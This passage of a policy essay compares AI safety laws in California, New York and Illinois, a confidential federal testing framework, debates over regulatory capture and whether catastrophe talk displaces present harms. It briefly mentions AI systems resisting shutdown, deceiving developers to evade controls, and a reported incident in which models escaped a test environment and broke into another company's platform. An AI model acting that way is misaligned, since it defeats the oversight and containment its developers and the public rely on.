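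Early drafts went further than the final bill. The March version would have created a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records. An April draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have let developers make a "positive safety determination" before training a model if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that it would have hazardous capabilities. This safety label, which developers would have given to their own models, would have exempted them from most of the bill's duties. Legislators had dropped it by the time they passed the bill. In August they also replaced the planned oversight agency with a board, removed the threat of perjury charges and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any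 harm occurred.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was still demanding when it reached the governor. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026.

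The shutdown duty came from the field of AI safety, whose researchers had worried for years that an advanced system might resist attempts to switch it off. The drafters also told developers to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, which a critic of AI safety could also have said. Both criticisms are good, and both also apply to the law Newsom signed a year later.

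### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's advice to rely on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turned a voluntary industry practice into a legal duty. In the bill's findings, legislators wrote that major developers "have already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model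 weights and the danger from models the company uses only internally. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, and they may not make false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 sets no thresholds of its own. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that developers only have to say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a promise like the one made in Seoul becomes enforceable once a company writes it into that framework. The company can later remove the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

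The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reproduces a letter in which Anthropic made the best case for this approach. The company said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed. Without a law, it argued, developers of increasingly powerful models would have growing reasons to cut back their safety programmes to compete. This is a serious argument, because a voluntary pledge puts the companies that keep it at a disadvantage. Because the bill formalized existing practices, it also required little that was new from companies already following them.

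The committee lists what legislators removed to meet the opposition's concerns:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- a maximum penalty of $10 million, now $1 million
- public disclosure of risk assessments for models in internal use, now confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services
- the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers
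- whistleblower protection for contractors
- a revenue threshold of $100 million for the fullest duties, now $500 million

They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Loss of control of a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a case like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 would not count unless somebody got hurt. A developer might still have to report it under the category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if there is evidence that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The deception clause comes almost directly from alignment research, and few legislators could have written it five years earlier.

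Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This is hard to dispute because audits were removed.

Industry groups, by contrast, thought the penalties were too harsh. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told legislators that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The objection to the fine is weak, because $1 million is the maximum and is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could have to pay it.

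Their objection to the revenue test is much stronger. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model, and quoted the governor's own working group, which had warned against thresholds based on company size. SB 53 does give some duties, including incident reporting, to smaller developers whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations. But its civil penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would face no fine under it. The legislature defended this in its findings by saying that it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier and might need to legislate again.

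### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York first passed a stronger bill, but then closely followed California's model.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the act also covered smaller models that a developer had made by distillation (using a frontier model to train a smaller one with similar abilities) at a compute cost above $5 million.

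Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair description of the ban, since nobody has settled what makes a risk of catastrophe unreasonable. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

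Legislators dealt with the vagueness by removing the ban instead of defining it. They also dropped the separate rule for distilled models and replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final Act also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, MultiState notes.

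The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. It is stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and they have 72 hours to report an incident, where California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, can write further reporting rules. The office's budget and rule-making power may matter more than the wording of the duties, but the Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

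### Illinois's SB 315

The third state was Illinois, whose Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026 after four floor amendments. The General Assembly gave the bill final approval on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Five senators voted against it, and the House vote was unanimous. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and that Anthropic representatives attended when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

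The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires frameworks to cover the same ten topics. Illinois added the country's first requirement for annual independent audits, as well as a yearly disclosure statement and New York's 72-hour deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028.

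Other Illinois bills had proposed more than SB 315. An earlier one with the same short title, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have required a state department to review the legal definitions as technology changed. *HB4705* would have required child protection plans and placed duties on large chatbot providers. SB 315 has neither, so the state's "AI safety" law does not address child safety, the kind parents are most likely to ask about.

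Scott Wisor, policy director of the campaign group Secure AI, who helped shape SB 315, described a deeper weakness to Dougherty. An evaluator under the new law checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. Wisor still called the law "a huge step forward", and next wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release.

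Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the states' similar laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will release the same models everywhere. OpenAI had told an Illinois Senate committee in April that it would welcome this, although it still preferred a federal law.

### What the state laws cover

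The table compares SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, with the three laws that followed.

| Law | Developers covered | What counts as catastrophic | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tune one at a cost above $10 million | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, no release at unreasonable risk, yearly audit | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% |
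| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, but incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million |
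| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as the RAISE Act, plus yearly audit; disclosure statement every year | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train could have faced a $10 million penalty, ten times the maximum for a first violation under any of the later laws.

The later definition of catastrophe requires more than a certain number of deaths. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 had also covered crimes of recklessness and gross negligence, and other grave harms of comparable severity. The later definition omits those clauses,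 so an accident may not qualify. For example, a model that managed railway signals could make a mistake that killed sixty people without using a weapon or committing murder.

No row of the table covers a hiring tool that turns down qualified applicants because of their race, however many it rejects. A lost job is neither an injury nor damage to property. The later laws also require the casualties to come from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up gradually, as structural harm does almost by definition. They would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one conversation at a time, even if the total harm were enormous. The three later laws also expressly exempt the lawful activities of the federal government.

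Supporters can answer that these laws were never meant to do everything. All three state that their duties add to those in other laws, so an employer who discriminates is still liable under civil rights law. This is a good answer to the charge that legislators permitted such harms, but a less convincing defence of the laws' titles. California's title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is accurate. New York and Illinois put "AI safety" or "Artificial Intelligence Safety" in theirs. When a company truthfully says it complies with a state's AI safety law, customers may think someone has checked for much more than weapons, crimes and loss of control.

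### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government returned to testing frontier models in 2026, but this time companies' participation would be voluntary. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a framework under which companies would show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public. Companies had agreed to a similar arrangement at Bletchley.

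Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework gives the government a 30-day preview of frontier models. The tests and the thresholds for which models qualify are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and officials planned to discuss the final version with companies the next day.

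Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and a detailed weapons test might teach its readers something dangerous. But officials could disclose who does the testing, and what they do when a model performs badly, without revealing the questions. California requires large developers to publish how they judge whether a model is dangerous, but the federal government does not publish its own method.

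Four days after the announcement, Tucker (2026) found in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details were still confidential. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. As of early December 2026, a participating developer can tell customers that the government examined its model before release, but customers have no public standard for judging what that examination involved.

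## Who pushed for safety rules, and what the rules displaced

Safety frameworks went from company policy to state law in about two years, and people disagree about why. Critics of corporate power think AI companies encouraged talk of distant catastrophe because it drew attention away from the harm their products were already doing. Critics of regulation think the largest companies encouraged such talk to burden their competitors with regulation. Safety advocates think that legislators acted because the danger is real and that most companies fought them. Both groups of critics suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public.

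### Companies and distant risks

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with the American tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied the tobacco companies, but Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives did something new by warning that their own products might one day wipe out civilisation. European politicians were then discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems. In this account, talk of extinction made those problems look small and implied that only the companies could control what they had built. An essay in the magazine Undark adds that companies have a motive to point to a hypothetical threat, because they give up far less that way than by dealing with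 harms they are already causing.

Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and incorporated his AI company, xAI, the same month, which gives some support to the charge of hypocrisy. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign that letter, so their decision to keep training models is weak evidence for the charge. In May, they did sign a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

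Kayser-Bril also says that Ursula von der Leyen repeated that statement in a September 2023 speech and then, "a few months later", pushed to weaken the AI Act. But the Commission's proposal to delay the Act's high-risk rules came more than two years after the speech. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw the power of the story and kept telling it than that they planned any of this together.

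### Incumbents and their rivals

In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argues that would-be regulators, including leaders of the AI industry, are trying to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". Petti thinks a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public knowing less about AI and without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. He does not accuse the industry of lying, and describes many researchers' belief in superintelligence as almost religious. The article also reports that Anthropic's alignment science lead sees a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade.

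People can support safety rules out of sincere belief, self-interest or both. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen compared AI regulation to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers made money from the ban. On this view, a few AI companies could profit from rules that honest campaigners had demanded. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so it has its own reasons to oppose regulation, but the theory explains how regulatory capture could happen without a conspiracy.

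The best evidence for the claim that AI companies sought safety rules to limit competition came in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most capable models. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, although Altman said the rules should spare start-ups and open-source projects. Congress never created the licence, and two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

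The laws that passed don't fit well with the theory that large AI companies wanted safety rules to hold back start-ups and open models. SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for companies with large revenues, so a start-up competing with OpenAI has fewer duties than OpenAI does. The EU AI Act exempts many open-source systems. Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) documents that Google had asked for such an exemption in 2021, which would be an odd request if Google wanted to suppress open models.

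SB 1047 is a better example for the critics. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and some developers feared liability for what others did with theirs. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, non-profits and other organisations, asked for open-source exceptions throughout the bill. But Meta and IBM, which founded the Alliance, are much older than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the dispute was not really between incumbents and newcomers.

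The critics' best current example is the unpublished White House testing framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to release it. The administration had previewed it to selected companies and had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A developer cannot prepare for a review whose terms it has not seen, so the secrecy helps the big companies whatever the reason for it. However, the framework is voluntary, so it puts no legal burden on those left out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had criticised SB 53 as too weak, co-led the campaign for publication, so some supporters of stronger safety regulation also object to the advantage for incumbents.

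### Who fought the bills

Safety advocates' simpler explanation is that informed people looked at the technology and became worried. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, long before ChatGPT, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. Such estimates are guesses, but they predate the AI Act, so nobody could have made them to distract from it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected scientists, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident has since shown that models can get out of a test environment and break into another company's platform, though that is far less than causing human extinction.

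Advocates also point to what companies did when legislators proposed binding rules.

| Measure | One of its main demands | Company positions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic sought amendments, then judged that the benefits likely outweighed the costs. |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (2025) | Assess and reduce four named systemic risks | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI signed. Meta refused. |
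| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly independent audit | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. |

SB 1047 was the only one of the three state bills that would have prohibited a release because of the risk, and three of the biggest developers opposed it. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of Kayser-Bril's argument, because the bill dealt only with catastrophe, and companies that wanted legislators to concentrate on catastrophe should have supported it. The evidence fits much better with the claim that companies prefer *voluntary* rules. Developers willingly promised the White House and the Seoul summit that they would manage extreme risks, but were much less willing when California proposed to require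 it by law.

Company support grew as the bills came to resemble what companies already did. Illinois's SB 315 is a partial exception, because OpenAI accepted outside audits that California's SB 53 did not require. OpenAI also supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which offered developers protection from liability.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which contradicts the idea that all companies fought regulation. The law obliged competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already followed, so a company seeking commercial advantage would have supported it. A company that sincerely feared catastrophe would have done the same, so the endorsement does not show which motive Anthropic had.

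### Lobbying and elections

Federal lobbying by the AI developers is growing fast from a low base. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter. In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

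These figures show that companies want influence, but not what they want it for. American disclosure forms list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on without giving its position. Large companies also lobby on many things besides AI safety. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts $20 million of lobbying in a single quarter by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations, but the total does not show how much they spent fighting safety rules.

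Election spending is larger than lobbying spending and easier to interpret. AI developers, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is about 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Much of it went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

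The AI donors that the Campaign Legal Center groups together as "Big AI" funded opposite sides. Leading the Future, whose main funders include an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, set out to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promote them, as Stan describes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to the rival Public First network, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

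*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had written New York's RAISE Act. That is over 20 times the Act's maximum penalty for a first violation, so the companies were clearly not fighting over the fines. Leading the Future probably wanted to make an example of Bores before other legislators copied the bill.

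Bores lost in June, but said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future then held back, and only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went on contested general election races. Most of the Republicans the super PACs had backed lost in November (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. This is probably too strong, since Public First is itself a party to the fight and voters had many other concerns.

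This is good evidence for safety advocates' claim that a well-funded part of the industry fought state rules. It is much weaker evidence that money decided what the laws contained, because New York had already cut back the RAISE Act before the primary, and Illinois passed a stricter law in the middle of the campaign.

### Fellowships, experts and access

Safety advocates have rich backers too. Brendan Bordelon reported for *Politico* in October 2023 that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains and places the fellows. Open Philanthropy's main funder was Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic. Bordelon later reported that the foundation had given the RAND Corporation, a large research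 institute, more than $15 million that year, and that RAND had helped shape the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order.

Critics are right that this is influence, and that a congressional office short of technical staff will tend to accept a free expert's view of which risks matter. But the results were modest, and the safety movement did not capture Washington. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, and the executive order lasted less than 15 months.

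For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. These are the perceptions of a small group and cannot show how often companies succeed, but they do suggest that lobbying totals miss the most important channel, agenda-setting.

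*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines 18 reports from committees that American states had set up to study AI. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's heard from Microsoft and Google. None of the 18 reports discusses the risk of AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, although some trace of that concern should appear if companies used their access to spread fear of a machine takeover. The reports consistently give more space to AI's benefits than to its risks, so companies may have had less need for doomsday stories than Kayser-Bril supposes.

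### Rigorous science and immature science

Yew and Judge describe a subtler kind of influence. They borrow from the legal scholar Tim Wu the idea that technology can lower the cost of law to a company. Some technologies help a company avoid existing rules. Others help it change the rules that are coming, which is usually the job of lobbyists, and Yew and Judge put safety evaluations in this group. Their argument goes like this:

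1. A company adopts a voluntary safety framework.
2. It presents the framework's tests as rigorous, so that the commitment looks reliable.
3. When legislators propose binding rules, it says the science of testing is too young for detailed law.
4. Companies and governments then pay for more research. This makes the tests look more scientific, which strengthens the case for voluntary commitments, while the law waits.

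In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises "science-backed" evaluations that indicate with high precision whether a model has reached a threshold, and Anthropic refers to "strong evidence" in its own framework. Yet in 2023 OpenAI told the US government that risk evaluation was "nascent", and in 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

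The documents show that companies said both things, but not that they did so to delay regulation. Yew and Judge add that they are not calling the tests ineffective. Companies could have said both in good faith. The "nascent" quotations date from 2023 and 2024 and the confident ones from 2025, and a young science can improve in a year or two. A test can also be good enough for a developer to take precautions based on its results, but too unsettled to write into a statute that legislators will rarely update.

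Amodei is a particularly poor example of a company leader citing the immaturity of the science to stop a law. The same letter described "pushing AI companies to invest in developing this science" as a benefit, and Amodei told Governor Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its framework would not alter current uses of Claude, as a sign that such frameworks might change little. But the framework was mainly about future models, and Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4.

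Yew and Judge make a stronger case about the effects. SB 53 lets developers set every threshold, as one would expect if legislators had accepted that the science was too immature for them to set any themselves. Government testing adds credibility but may not give the public more information, since the British institute often does not publish its results. Companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also help fund outside evaluation research through the AI Safety Fund. Yew and Judge compare this to credit rating agencies, which had reasons to please the banks that paid them.

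A company that says safety tests are too unreliable to support a law cannot consistently use those tests to prove that no law is needed. Immature science is a good reason to keep numerical thresholds out of a statute, but a bad reason to reject outside audits or publication of test methods, because these are how the science improves.

### The displacement hypothesis

Talk of catastrophe might crowd out attention to present harms, even if nobody planned it. The editors of *Nature* thought so in 2023, when they told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* takes as its starting point. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a related argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible.

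*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from today's harms. This requires that the hype exists, that the talk caused it, and that it draws attention away from those harms. The second step looks weak, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear without either causing the other. The third is doubtful too, because companies worry a great deal about immediate harms that damage their brands.

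"Attention" can also mean public concern, legislation, or money for enforcement. The public can worry about bias while legislators write laws about weapons, and legislators can pass a discrimination law that nobody has the money to enforce.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested displacement directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in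 tone would not affect the answers.

The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the chance of false positives.

| Outcome | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after adjustment |
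| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after adjustment | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after adjustment | +0.11, not significant |

The only evidence of displacement is a 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which did not appear in the larger third study. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

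This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias and job losses. But participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. The main questions also let participants rate every risk as very worrying, whereas a newspaper editor or a minister has to choose which risks to focus on.

Warning people about extinction is also a poor way to get them to act. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab published a randomised, pre-registered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored highest, at 100. Job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of the eleven harms tested. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.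 Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did.

Trippenbach and colleagues got a similar result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents. Messages about existential risk performed worst, while those about jobs and children performed best. The two studies differ on how well job loss motivates people, but both suggest that extinction is too weak a message to crowd out other public concerns. More plausibly, the extinction message has harmed the safety movement itself, which may have spent years leading with its least persuasive argument.

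### Legislative attention

These experiments on ordinary voters cannot settle what happened in legislatures, because voters do not draft codes of practice. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, argues that stories about AI narrow the choices policymakers consider. It compares one text each from people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI and critics of present harms. The comparison shows how differently the three camps think, but it cannot show which of them officials listened to.

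Official documents are better evidence, and they contain little about extinction. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) examined EU policy documents and media articles from around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. The main themes were cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power across regions, education about AI, and large-scale risks. Only the last is close to the AI Act's concept of systemic risk, and it applies just as well to a biased model with millions of users.

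In the American state reports, present harms dominate the discussion of risk. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the reports with a database of academic and other literature on AI risk:

| Risk | Share of the literature that mentions it | Share of the 18 state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
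| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 48% | 0% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 41% | 16% |

The paper's text gives 13% instead of 16% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but 16% is closer to a share that 18 reports could produce. If anything was displaced in these reports, it was catastrophic risk. Yet California and Illinois, which both have committees in the sample, later passed laws about catastrophic risk, so the topics a committee writes about are evidently a poor guide to what its legislature will enact.

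In the same reports, the committees often discussed bias, but usually as a fault in a model that a risk assessment could catch. Even when superintelligence didn't come up, they seldom asked how to address structural harm when the institution using the model, such as a police force or a lender, already treats groups unequally.

African governments also tend to emphasise economic development over safety. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with the strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They rated the emphasis on economic development as high in every strategy, but attention to safety as high in only two, those of Nigeria and Morocco, and as low in six. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the prevailing view when he said, "Our slumber worries me more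 than AI."

Where African governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan regret that longer-term dangers got so little attention. They assigned the ratings by judgement, and other readers might score some countries differently, but hope of growth clearly competes with present harms for attention in these documents much more than fear of extinction does.

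Counts of enacted laws support the same conclusion. American states had one AI-related law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to figures that Migineishvili and colleagues cite. The total is not broken down by subject, but none of those laws imposed safety duties on frontier developers, because California enacted the first law to do so in September 2025. Legislators were therefore passing many other AI laws while concern about extinction was said to be distracting them.

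The EU's Code of Practice is the best evidence for displacement. Its drafters had to choose which risks to put on a short list, and they dropped discrimination but kept weapons and loss of control. The EU's postponement of the rules for hiring tools is weaker evidence, because late standards explain it at least as well as a preference for distant dangers does. Displacement seems most likely when a small group drafts a document with limited room, and there is little sign of it across legislatures as a whole.

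### Enforcement money

A rule against discrimination does little for a rejected applicant if no official has time to investigate. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 it announced a tenth of that, £10 million, to help existing regulators in areas such as privacy, finance and medicines prepare for AI.

The tenfold funding gap is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks. The regulators already had budgets and staff, whereas the institute had to hire specialists and buy computing power from scratch. The institute also worked on bias at first. Showing displacement would require evidence that ministers would have given the regulators more money if nobody had been worried about catastrophe, and the budgets alone cannot provide that.

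The AI Office's small evaluation unit and the national authorities responsible for high-risk systems both look short of resources, so the EU has not obviously funded one kind of enforcement at the expense of the other.

In the United States, enforcement against biased hiring tools weakened for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. A rejected applicant would most naturally use this legal theory to challenge a screening tool.

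## How a system can comply with safety rules and still do structural harm

More money for enforcement would help a rejected job applicant only if some rule covered what happened. Inspectors check what legislators wrote down, and anyone who writes a safety rule has to make five choices:

1. which harms count
2. how severe a harm must be
3. whether assessors look at one system or at everyone's combined use of it
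4. who supplies the evidence
5. whether anyone may question the system's purpose

Safety rules can miss structural harm at each step of compliance. Several research teams have studied one example, New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools, since it took effect in July 2023. The law works like many safety rules, although it isn't called a safety law. A company commissions a test, publishes the result and may then use the system.

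An employer may use a covered tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor's main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

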